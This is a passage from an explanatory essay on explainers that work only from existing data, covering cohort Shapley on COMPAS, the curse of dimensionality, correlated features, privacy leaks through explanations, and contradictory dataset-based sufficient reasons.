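A difference in predictions could also reflect a difference in recorded outcomes, so Mase and colleagues repeated the calculation using actual rearrests within two years instead of the predictions. The average attribution of race was +0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White defendants, about half as large as for the predictions. By this measure, Black defendants were rearrested less often than COMPAS predicted, and White defendants more often.

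The attributions describe groups of similar defendants rather than the exact calculation behind one score. The five features have 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 possible combinations. Defendants who share a combination always belong to the same cohorts, so they receive the same attributions even if COMPAS gave them different scores because of information outside the dataset. The 5,278 people can therefore receive at most 120 different explanations, compared with at most two from DLIME, and each explanation covers an average of at least about 44 people.

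The attributions are deterministic for the given records, but another sample of defendants would have produced somewhat different ones. To estimate this uncertainty, Mase and colleagues gave the defendants random weights and recalculated the attributions 1,000 times. The racial differences in the prediction errors were larger than this uncertainty could explain. Mase and colleagues nevertheless draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, because a relevant feature missing from the data could change the size of the effects or even reverse their direction.

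## What is lost when only existing data are examined

An explainer with free access to the black box can change one feature of an application and keep the rest fixed. With only existing data, it can only compare the applicant with other people who applied, and they usually differ from her in several ways at once. Most of the disadvantages of using only existing data follow from this.

### Neighbours that are far away

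Real neighbours become distant as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and 10,000 past applicants are spread evenly over all combinations. A cube that holds 1% of them has sides of length 0.01^(1/d), where d is the number of features.

| Features | Side of a cube holding 1% of the records | Records expected in a cube of side 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1 |
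| 10 | 0.63 | 0.000001 |
| 30 | 0.86 | practically none |

If debts range from 0 to 50,000 and the model has 30 features, the cube containing the applicant's 100 nearest neighbours covers a debt range of about 43,000. A surrogate fitted to those neighbours therefore describes the model over nearly the whole range of debts.

A smaller neighbourhood makes the coefficients unreliable. A linear surrogate for 30 features has 31 coefficients, including the intercept, so with fewer than 31 records infinitely many surrogates fit perfectly. With 40 records the fit has one solution, but it depends heavily on which 40 people happened to apply. Zafar and Khan warn in *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* that using only the nearest neighbours may give very noisy results, especially when classes overlap, which is why DLIME uses whole clusters.

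Cohort Shapley has a form of the same problem. Suppose the bank counts two debts as similar only if they are equal, and no two applicants share a value on any feature. Whichever feature comes first then narrows the applicant's cohort to her alone, so it gets the whole difference between her output of 0.9 and the average of 0.5, and the others get nothing. Each of the four features comes first equally often, so each gets 0.1 on average, regardless of how the model uses them.

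Wider bands help only up to a point. With five equal bands per feature and independent features, matching on one feature after another shrinks a cohort of 10,000 to 2,000, 400, 80, 16 and then about three. If the outputs in the cohort of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.2, narrowing it to three people typically moves the average by about 0.1 by chance, even if the model ignores the fifth feature. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that such averages become hard to estimate with many features and few records.

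The best reply is that real data are not spread evenly. Thirty financial features may mostly reflect a few underlying facts, such as income and debt, in which case the relevant row of the table is nearer to four features than to 30. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) cites an earlier result that searching for nearest neighbours in high dimensions is meaningful only if the data have clusters or some other structure. When the data have clusters, the "neighbours" are any members of the right cluster rather than the single closest record, which supports DLIME's use of clusters.

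Neighbours can also be informative when all distances look alike. In simulations with noisy data, *The Curse Revisited* (2021) found that the two closest points became, in relative terms, as far apart as the two furthest. In some of these settings, though, a point's nearest neighbour was still very likely to be its true neighbour.

This reply shows that the program may find the right people for comparison, but not that a straight line describes the model well across the distance between them. Artificial inputs don't automatically solve this problem either. Amoukou and Brunel point out that LIME's kernel width is particularly hard to set in high dimensions. But a program that can freely query a smooth model needs only 31 queries to measure the effect of a small change in each of 30 features, while no number of past applications guarantees that these effects can be measured.

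### Features that always move together

Suppose the bank records monthly income twice, once from payslips (x₁) and once from bank statements (x₂), and the two figures agree in every past application. Consider the models

$$f(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

The output on each existing record is the same for any w. On those records, a model that uses only payslips (w = 1), one that uses only statements (w = 0) and one that averages them (w = 0.5) give identical results. Statisticians say that the data do not identify w. One artificial input is enough to find w, because the model returns w when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

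More records of the same kind don't help. If the two incomes differ slightly but have a correlation of 0.99, a linear regression can in principle separate them, but the variance of each coefficient is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the standard error is about seven times as large as it would be without the correlation.

An explainer must still assign weights to correlated features, so its own settings determine how it divides the weight among them. Björklund and colleagues note that the Lasso penalty tends to favour one of several correlated features, while ridge regression tends to spread the weight among them. They used both penalties for images, where neighbouring pixels are correlated. For the same model and the same file, a bank could thus get "payslip income" as a reason with Lasso and two reasons of half the size with ridge, even though both explanations would be deterministic.

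Cohort Shapley splits credit equally between identical features, which can change the ranking. Suppose debt contributes 0.30 and income 0.15, but the file contains three identical debt columns. Each debt column gets 0.10, so income ranks first. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that strongly related features can split their importance so that both appear unimportant. They also cite a warning that, in discrimination studies, race can look less important than it is if the data also include a close proxy for it.

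If two columns match for every past applicant, the model's output for those applicants is the same whichever column it uses. The choice starts to matter when a new applicant's payslip shows 3,000 and their bank statement shows 2,000. It can also matter to a regulator who wants to know whether the model uses a forbidden feature or a permitted one that happens to match it.

### True to the model or true to the data

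Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reflect only the model's calculation or also the relationships among features in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe this as a choice between two ways to define the value of a coalition:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Here X is a randomly chosen person, and X_S̄ is that person's values on the features outside S. The observational value on the left averages over people who resemble the applicant on the features in S, as cohort Shapley does. The interventional value on the right averages over hybrids, as Kernel SHAP normally does.

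An example from Chen and colleagues shows the difference. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional contributions are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the weights. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and follow a bell curve, the observational contributions are

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

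At a correlation of 0.8, x₂ gets 2.4 and x₃ gets 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 2.5. Knowing one feature's value gives some information about the other's, so each feature gets some of the other's credit. When the features are independent, the two definitions agree.

The same mechanism credits features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The interventional contribution of body mass index (BMI) was zero because it wasn't in the model. When they included BMI in the observational calculation, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell, because BMI is correlated with features such as waist size.

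To see which definition gives loan applicants better advice, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features under each definition, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much more with the interventional ranking.

That result is almost guaranteed, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. In a linear model, a feature's interventional contribution equals the change in the output when the average replaces the applicant's value, so the experiment ranked features by the same quantity it then measured. The experiment also assumed that applicants can change one feature at a time. Someone who moves to a better-paid job may raise her income but lose her years in the job, and neither ranking accounts for that.

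The case for crediting features that a model doesn't use, but that are correlated with ones it does, is strongest when the model is used only to study something else. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

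A simpler method, the interventional ranking from an elastic net, did about as well. An elastic net combines the Lasso and ridge penalties, so the model itself spreads the weight over correlated genes. Training it took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even a biologist who wants explanations that are true to the data may not need an observational explainer.

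Another reason to credit features that a model does not use is to detect indirect discrimination, as in the study of COMPAS scores with cohort Shapley. Chen and colleagues agree that observational values can reveal the proxies behind such discrimination, but note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find them.

Amoukou and Brunel wrote in 2026 that the debate was continuing. They propose a minimum requirement that both sides could accept: a feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. Under this rule, BMI could get credit, but a randomly assigned application number couldn't.

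They also show that Shapley values can violate the rule locally even when all features are independent. Suppose the bank's model uses income and debt for small loans, and age and years in the job for large ones. Age can still receive a contribution when an applicant wants a small loan, because coalitions that leave out the loan size average over large loans as well. The two definitions agree when features are independent, so choosing the observational one wouldn't remove this error.

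### What the model does elsewhere

Suppose no past applicant asked for more than 50,000, and a programming error makes the model output a default risk of 0.01 for every larger loan. A single query about a loan of 60,000 would reveal the error, but an explainer that uses only past applications can't, however many applicants it explains.

Examining only existing data is a serious handicap for finding faults. An explanation can't reveal the pattern that triggers a backdoor, such as one planted in a road-sign classifier, if no image in the dataset contains that pattern. Two sufficient reasons can also each hold for every record in a file but contradict each other on an input outside it.

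Using only existing data protects an auditor from one kind of deception, in which an unfair model produces fair-looking outputs for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. But this protection depends on the model's owner not knowing which records the auditor will use. An owner who knows can make the model treat the applicants in those records fairly and others unfairly.

Defenders of existing data can reply that a model's output on strange inputs is often arbitrary, so a supposed fault may never affect anybody. Mase and colleagues make a related point about a common test of a feature's importance, which shuffles the feature's values among the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They consider the test persuasive only when it indicates that a feature matters little, because a large loss could mean either that the feature is important or that the model extrapolates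 badly to the impossible records that shuffling creates.

The reply is weaker when conditions change. In a recession, applicants with high incomes and high debts might go from rare to common. Björklund and colleagues note that SLISE can explain a model on newly collected data without needing the true outcomes, so the bank could use this month's applications without waiting to see who defaults. That helps once the new applicants have arrived, but to learn beforehand how its model would treat them, the bank would have to invent examples.

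### The dataset as a hidden setting

Adding a single record can change an explanation even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 only for (1, 1, 0), cohort Shapley gave zero to all three features because the dataset lacked that combination. With that record added, the first two features get −1/12 each and the third gets 1/24.

The bank can also influence the explanation by choosing which records to include. If it would rather not mention age, it could compare a 22-year-old applicant only with other applicants in their early twenties and call them her peers. If the age band for similarity is wide enough, everyone in the file would count as similar to her in age, so adding age to a coalition would never change the cohort. Cohort Shapley would then give age exactly zero, even if the model adds 0.3 to the risk of everyone under 25.

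An explanation can depend on the data's columns as well as its rows. In the health survey, the observational contributions of age and waist size depended on whether the calculation included BMI, which the model didn't use. A bank could make one feature look less important by adding several others that are correlated with it.

SHAP has much the same weakness, since a background of people in their early twenties would shrink the contribution it assigns to age. LIME is less exposed because it takes only summaries from the data, such as quartiles, but different quartiles can still change its explanation. Explainers that use only existing data depend more on the choice of data than either of these, because the same file supplies both the comparison group and every input on which they observe the model.

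Existing data can also include impossible records, such as one in which a clerk has typed an age of 220. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on data cleaning to remove impossible combinations.

Björklund and colleagues present dependence on the dataset as an advantage, as in their comparison of 2s with 3s. They are right as long as the user states the question. A bank can fix and publish its rule for selecting records in advance, like any other setting. It could also repeat the calculation with random weights on the records to see how much the result depends on individual people. Mase and colleagues did this for COMPAS and found more uncertainty for a single defendant than for the average of a group.

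### Who has the records

An explainer based on existing data needs records, which outsiders often can't get. Random probing needs access to the model instead, and which of the two is harder to get depends on who wants the explanation. A refused applicant might be able to query a lender's online form a hundred times, but the lender won't give her its customer file. The COMPAS researchers had thousands of records and scores but no access to the model.

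Even the bank may lose the file it needs to reproduce old explanations, because privacy rules may require it to delete records.

### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also reveal whose records a company holds. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained on a clinic's patients, a positive answer would reveal that the person was a patient there.

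In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured this risk for a method that explains a prediction by returning the training records that influenced it most. They trained logistic regression models on about 2,000 records each, requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether the method returned that record. If it did, an attacker could be certain that the record was in the training data.

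| Dataset | One record returned | Five records returned | Ten records returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Dog and fish images | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Adult (personal incomes) | 10% | 21% | 28% |

The table gives the share of training records that the method revealed. Unusual people were often more exposed. With five records returned, the method revealed every child under ten in the hospital data, although these children made up only 0.2% of the patients, or about four of 2,000. But in the income data, it revealed only 1% of people under 20, compared with 21% of everyone.

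Shokri and colleagues also tried to reconstruct whole datasets. Their program looked for inputs that were not influenced by the records it had already found, so that the next explanation had to return a new one. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish images, but only about 92 of the 2,000 income records and 81 of the 2,000 patient records. The attack works best when there are more features than records. The images had 2,048 features, while the other two datasets had 104 and 127.

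These figures are for a method that returns real records. DLIME and cohort Shapley return only coefficients or attributions, which should reveal less, but Shokri and colleagues did not test them. A very small group could still reveal another person's output. If a cohort contains only the applicant and one other person, and the bank publishes the cohort's average output of 0.7, an applicant who knows her own output is 0.9 can work out that the other person's is 0.5. Larger groups protect privacy better but make the explanation less local.

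Showing an applicant the record of a similar person who was approved is riskier. Such a record is a kind of counterfactual explanation, an input close to the applicant's own that gets the other result. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) notes that attackers can try to link the record to a known person and extract private details. Suppose the bank describes a successful applicant who is 58, works as a vet and owes 6,000. Anyone who knows the only vet of that age in town would learn how much that vet owes.

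One remedy is to publish only descriptions that fit at least two people. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports tests in which this usually protected sensitive details better but greatly reduced validity, the share of explanations that actually lead to the other result.

In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, attacks that used LIME's explanations did no better than guessing, so artificial inputs at first looked much safer. They attribute this to LIME's use of inputs unlike the training data, and regard it partly as a flaw, because their models had practically memorised many training records and a faithful explanation should have reflected that.

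Later research has weakened the case for artificial inputs. *DeepLeak* (2026) reports that its attacks on common explanation methods extracted up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier attacks. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, successfully attacked counterfactuals with methods designed for synthetic data. Even artificial counterfactuals can therefore expose training records.

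*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday also warn that a successful attack doesn't prove that the explanation caused the leak, because the attacker might have done as well with the predictions alone. One of the studies they review made that comparison on recordings of brain activity, where membership attacks were right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them.

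A SHAP explanation can also reveal the applicant's data to anyone who intercepts it. In the earlier linear example, the model added 0.02 to the risk for every 1,000 of debt, the average debt was 8,000, and the explanation attributed 0.14 to debt. Someone who knows the model and the average can divide 0.14 by 0.02 to find that the applicant's debt is 7 thousand above average, or 15,000. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that exact recovery is possible for linear regression with exact Shapley values. For other models and for approximate values, the attacker gets only an estimate.

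Using existing data therefore risks disclosing other people's records, in addition to the risks that many explainers share. This added risk is small if only the bank's staff see the explanations, but considerable if the bank sends customers real cases.

### Which costs matter depends on the purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither definition of a coalition's value is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the application. Most of the drawbacks of using existing data also depend on the application. A physicist who studies simulated particle jets has no use for jets that violate the conservation of energy, can generate more records, and has nobody's privacy to protect. An engineer looking for faults before a model's release loses much more by using only existing data, because the inputs that matter most to her are ones that nobody has submitted yet.

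Real applicants are the natural comparison for a refused applicant who wants to know how she differed from people the bank approved. But if she wants to know what to change, the relevant input is her own application with a lower debt. That record doesn't exist yet, though the bank can create it, query the model on it and tell her the result.

An explanation's purpose doesn't excuse all of its flaws. A surrogate fitted to 100 distant neighbours describes the model poorly near the applicant, and a bank that chooses its comparison group to hide the role of age misleads everyone. The bank could also use both real and artificial inputs. It could base its explanation on real applicants and then test it with a short, fixed list of artificial inputs, such as an application in which the payslip and the bank statement disagree. Because the list is fixed, the test would be as repeatable as the explanation.

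## Contradictory explanations from a limited dataset

An explainer that uses only existing data can check a sufficient reason only against the records in that data. Two reasons can both pass this check and still imply different decisions for a new applicant.

Amgoud and colleagues worked out what such explainers can and can't guarantee. They define a set of the input's values as a sufficient reason if no record in the dataset has the same values but a different class. This check involves no random draws, so an explainer that lists every sufficient reason is deterministic.

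### A reason that one new record refutes

The simplest example is a model with two binary features that outputs class 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The dataset contains only two of the four possible inputs.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Judging from the dataset alone, "feature 2 is 0" seems to be a sufficient reason for (0,0) to be in class 0, because the only other record has a 1 for that feature. But the model puts the unseen input (1,0) in class 1, even though its feature 2 is also 0. Over all four inputs, only the two values together guarantee class 0, though the dataset makes one of them seem unnecessary.

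A reason that holds for all possible inputs also holds for any dataset, so a complete list of the reasons a dataset supports includes every correct one, along with an unknown number of false ones. Adding records can only remove reasons from that list. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), therefore call dataset-based reasons "optimistic".

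### Three properties that no explainer can guarantee together

It seems reasonable to expect three things of an explainer. It should give at least one reason for every record. Each reason should contain only necessary values, so that dropping any of them would make the reason also apply to a record from another class. Reasons for different classes should never both apply to the same input, even one outside the dataset. Amgoud and colleagues proved that no explainer limited to a dataset can guarantee all three, extending a result Amgoud published in 2023.

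The proof needs only three records and three classes.

| Record | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A reason for A has to include "feature 2 is 1", because A and C are otherwise identical. That condition is also enough by itself, since no other record meets it. An explainer that always gives a reason and never includes unnecessary conditions must therefore give "feature 2 is 1" for A and, by the same argument, "feature 1 is 1" for B. These reasons contradict each other on the unseen input (1,1), because both apply to it but one implies class 0 and the other class 1.

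Record C is essential to the proof because, without it, the explainer could have used feature 1 for both records and avoided the contradiction. The theorem means that no explainer can rule out contradictions for all datasets, not that every dataset produces them.

The same conflict can arise with only two classes, as in this small file of loan decisions.

| Applicant | Missed a payment | Has a guarantor | Existing customer | Decision |
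|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | no | approved |
| Ben | no | no | no | refused |
| Carla | yes | no | yes | refused |
| David | no | no | yes | approved |

Ana differs from Ben only in having a guarantor, so her shortest reason is "has a guarantor". Carla differs from David only in having missed a payment, so hers is "missed a payment". For an applicant with both a guarantor and a missed payment, Ana's reason guarantees approval and Carla's guarantees refusal.

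A contradiction proves that at least one of the reasons is false for the model, but reasons can also be false without contradicting each other. In the two-feature example, "feature 2 is 0" for class 0 and "feature 2 is 1" for class 1 can never both apply, so they don't contradict each other, yet both are false.

These short reasons can be defended as true statements about the file. The bank approved everyone in it who had a guarantor, and no later applicant can change that. But if Carla heard Ana's reason, she would probably read it as a rule and look for a guarantor, and the file doesn't show whether that would help her.

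Related work has found similar conflicts. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists seven sets of desirable properties that no counterfactual explainer can satisfy together. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that, in models made of explicit rules, a rule's conditions form a sufficient reason if the rule has no "negative overlap" (a conflict with a rule that gives a different output).

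### Why anyone accepts the risk

Checking a reason against a dataset takes very little computation. The program compares each record with the reason, so the time is at most proportional to the number of records times the number of features. For 10,000 records and 30 features, that is at most 300,000 comparisons.

Checking the same reason over all possible inputs is much harder. If the reason fixes five of 30 yes-or-no features, the other 25 have about 34 million possible combinations. Testing them all at 10,000 queries per second takes almost an hour, and with 60 features it would take more than 100,000 years.

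Access to the model's internals doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), Cooper and Amgoud cite a proof that checking a reason is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample quickly refutes a reason, but no known method can confirm in a reasonable time, for every model, that none exists. Specialised solvers can do so for some types of model, but among neural networks they have succeeded only with relatively small ones, according to Amgoud and colleagues.

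Finding a reason with no unnecessary features is also fast on a dataset. The method that Marques-Silva and colleagues published in 2025 takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features, whereas Cooper and Amgoud's earlier method scaled with the square of the number of features. For each record in another class, the program lists the features on which it differs from the applicant. A valid reason must include at least one feature from every list. The program starts with all the applicant's features and tries to drop them one by one, keeping a feature only if dropping it would leave the reason without any feature from some list.

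The order in which the program tries the features can change the result. In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, the shortest lists are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves features 2 and 4 as the reason, while the order 2, 3, 4, 1 leaves only feature 1. Neither reason includes an unnecessary feature, but rearranging the columns in a bank's data could change which one the program gives.

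There can also be very many reasons to choose from. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a type of dataset in which the number of minimal reasons doubles with every two additional features, so 30 features give 32,768. Always choosing the shortest reason is a natural rule but can be hard to apply, because deciding whether a reason of a given length exists is NP-complete.

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a faster search that usually finds a short reason. On 35 datasets, its reasons averaged 2.48 features, close to the lowest possible average of 2.36. The paper's worked example has nine records and five features, A to E. For one input, the shortest reason uses A, C and D, while the 2025 method returns A, B, C and E. Both reasons are valid on the dataset, and both procedures are repeatable.

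### The antelope and the crow

Amgoud and colleagues illustrate the contradictions with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features and sorted into seven classes such as mammal, bird and fish. They assume a black box that classifies all 101 correctly. "Gives milk" is then a sufficient reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal, because every animal in the dataset that gives milk is a mammal. Likewise, "has feathers" is a sufficient reason for classifying the crow as a bird. These explanations contradict each other because an unseen animal could have both features, and the black box can't classify it as both a mammal and a bird.

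The contradiction involves an animal that is not known to exist. If the user knows that a combination of features is impossible, the explainer can take this into account, and Amgoud and colleagues suggest such constraints as a way to resolve some conflicts. But users may be just as confident in ruling out a combination that is possible and merely missing from their records. Someone with no records of egg-laying mammals, for example, might have ruled out the platypus.

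Their first remedy, the irrefutable explainer, keeps only reasons that don't conflict with any reason the dataset supports for another class. In the loan file, Ana's reason would become "has a guarantor and hasn't missed a payment", and Carla's would become "missed a payment and has no guarantor". Neither applies to the applicant with both a guarantor and a missed payment, so the contradiction disappears.

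This can make the reasons very long. The antelope's reason must include "no feathers" to rule out the crow's, and it must also rule out many more reasons supported by the other animals in the dataset. Amgoud and colleagues found a contradiction-free explanation for the antelope that uses 14 of the 16 features, including that the antelope isn't venomous, has four legs and breathes. They checked that dropping any one of the 14 would allow a contradiction.

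Irrefutable reasons also take longer to check. In the worst case, the time grows with the square of the number of records times the square of the number of features, which is about 90 billion steps for 10,000 records and 30 features.

The name "irrefutable" is also an overstatement. In the two-feature example, the irrefutable explainer still returns "feature 2 is 0" for the input (0,0) because no reason in that small dataset conflicts with it, but the unseen input (1,0) refutes it.

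Amgoud and colleagues argue that brevity is the right thing to sacrifice, because people have a right to an explanation and it should not be erroneous. Their argument is persuasive for a technical audit, but less so for a refused applicant, who would learn little from 14 reasons. A bank might do better to give her the short reason and describe it as a pattern among past applicants, not as a guarantee.

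### Choosing a tree to fill the gaps

A second remedy is to explain a surrogate model instead of the black box. The program builds a decision tree that gives the same class as the black box for every record in the dataset, which is always possible if the tree is large enough. It then looks for reasons that hold for all possible inputs to the tree, which is easy because a tree has a simple structure. Since the tree puts each input in exactly one class, these reasons can't contradict each other.

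For the zoo data, a standard tree-building algorithm split first on whether an animal gives milk. The antelope's reason is still "gives milk", but the crow's becomes "doesn't give milk and has feathers". An animal that gives milk and has feathers now fits only the antelope's reason.

A tree that split on feathers first would also fit all 101 animals. The crow's reason would be "has feathers" and the antelope's would be "has no feathers and gives milk", so the same unseen animal would count as a bird. Nothing in the dataset favors one tree over the other. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary, and that the surrogate's reasons may not be correct for the black box on other inputs. Always using the same algorithm makes the choice repeatable, but it is still arbitrary.

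*Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (Amgoud, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether someone will go hiking. In the dataset's seven records, everyone on vacation has no meeting and goes hiking, while everyone else has a meeting and doesn't go. A decision tree that splits on vacation and one that splits on meetings would both fit these records perfectly, but they would disagree about anyone who isn't on vacation and has no meeting, such as most people on a Saturday.

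Amgoud also considered a more cautious method there. It collects all the largest sets of reasons that are free of contradictions and keeps only the reasons found in every set. In the hiking example, no reason is in every set, so nobody gets an explanation.

An explainer that can query the hiking model needs only one artificial input, a person with neither a vacation nor a meeting, to find out which tree is right about such people.

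### New applicants join the dataset

Amgoud and colleagues' theory requires the explained input to be in the dataset. For a new applicant, the bank must first run the model on her application and add the result to the dataset. This ensures that an explanation exists, because the full set of her values is always a sufficient reason for her result.

Adding a new customer to the dataset can invalidate explanations that the bank has already given. Suppose the bank told Ana that her application was approved because she has a guarantor. Eva, who has a guarantor and a missed payment, then applies, and the model refuses her. "Has a guarantor" no longer guarantees approval, so a rerun for Ana would give "has a guarantor and hasn't missed a payment". The explainer is still deterministic, but Ana would have reason to complain, because her application hasn't changed.

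An applicant's reason can also be supported only by her own record. If she earns 31,417 and nobody else in the file earns exactly that, "income is 31,417" is a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous in it. The theory assumes that each feature has a limited number of values, so the bank would have to divide income into bands, as for cohort Shapley. The bank should also report how many other applicants a reason covers. A reason shared by 400 past applicants with the same result deserves more trust than one that only the applicant satisfies.

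### Reasons that new records can't refute

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, object that the remedies from 2024 can be too slow, give long reasons or depend on assumptions about unseen inputs. Their alternative is to accept only reasons that the dataset proves.

The method builds reasons by merging records. If two records in the same class differ in only one yes-or-no feature, that feature doesn't affect the class as long as the others keep their values, so the program can leave it out. It then merges the shortened reasons in the same way. To leave out a feature with more than two values, the program needs a matching record or reason for each value.

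In their example, the dataset contains six of the eight possible inputs with three features. The inputs (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) are both in class 0, so "features 1 and 2 are 0" is a proven reason. The ordinary check would also accept "feature 1 is 0" by itself. Merging can't produce "feature 1 is 0" because that reason would also cover (0,1,0), which isn't in the dataset.

Mencía and colleagues prove that merging yields exactly those reasons for which the dataset contains every input they cover. These reasons are true of the black box itself, so they never contradict each other, and they are the only dataset-based reasons that no new record can refute. This doesn't conflict with the incompatibility theorem, because the reasons often include features that are superfluous on the dataset.

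The drawback is again that proven reasons are long. Leaving out 13 yes-or-no features requires records with all 8,192 combinations of them, and leaving out 14 requires 16,384. With 10,000 past applicants and 30 such features, every proven reason would therefore need at least 17 features. It would usually need more, since real applicants rarely cover all the combinations.

The guarantee is more practical if the bank can query the model, because the records don't have to describe real people. To confirm a reason that uses 20 of 30 features, the bank can fix those 20 and run the model on all 1,024 combinations of the other ten. The check is repeatable and proves that the reason holds for every possible applicant, but most of the 1,024 inputs would be artificial.
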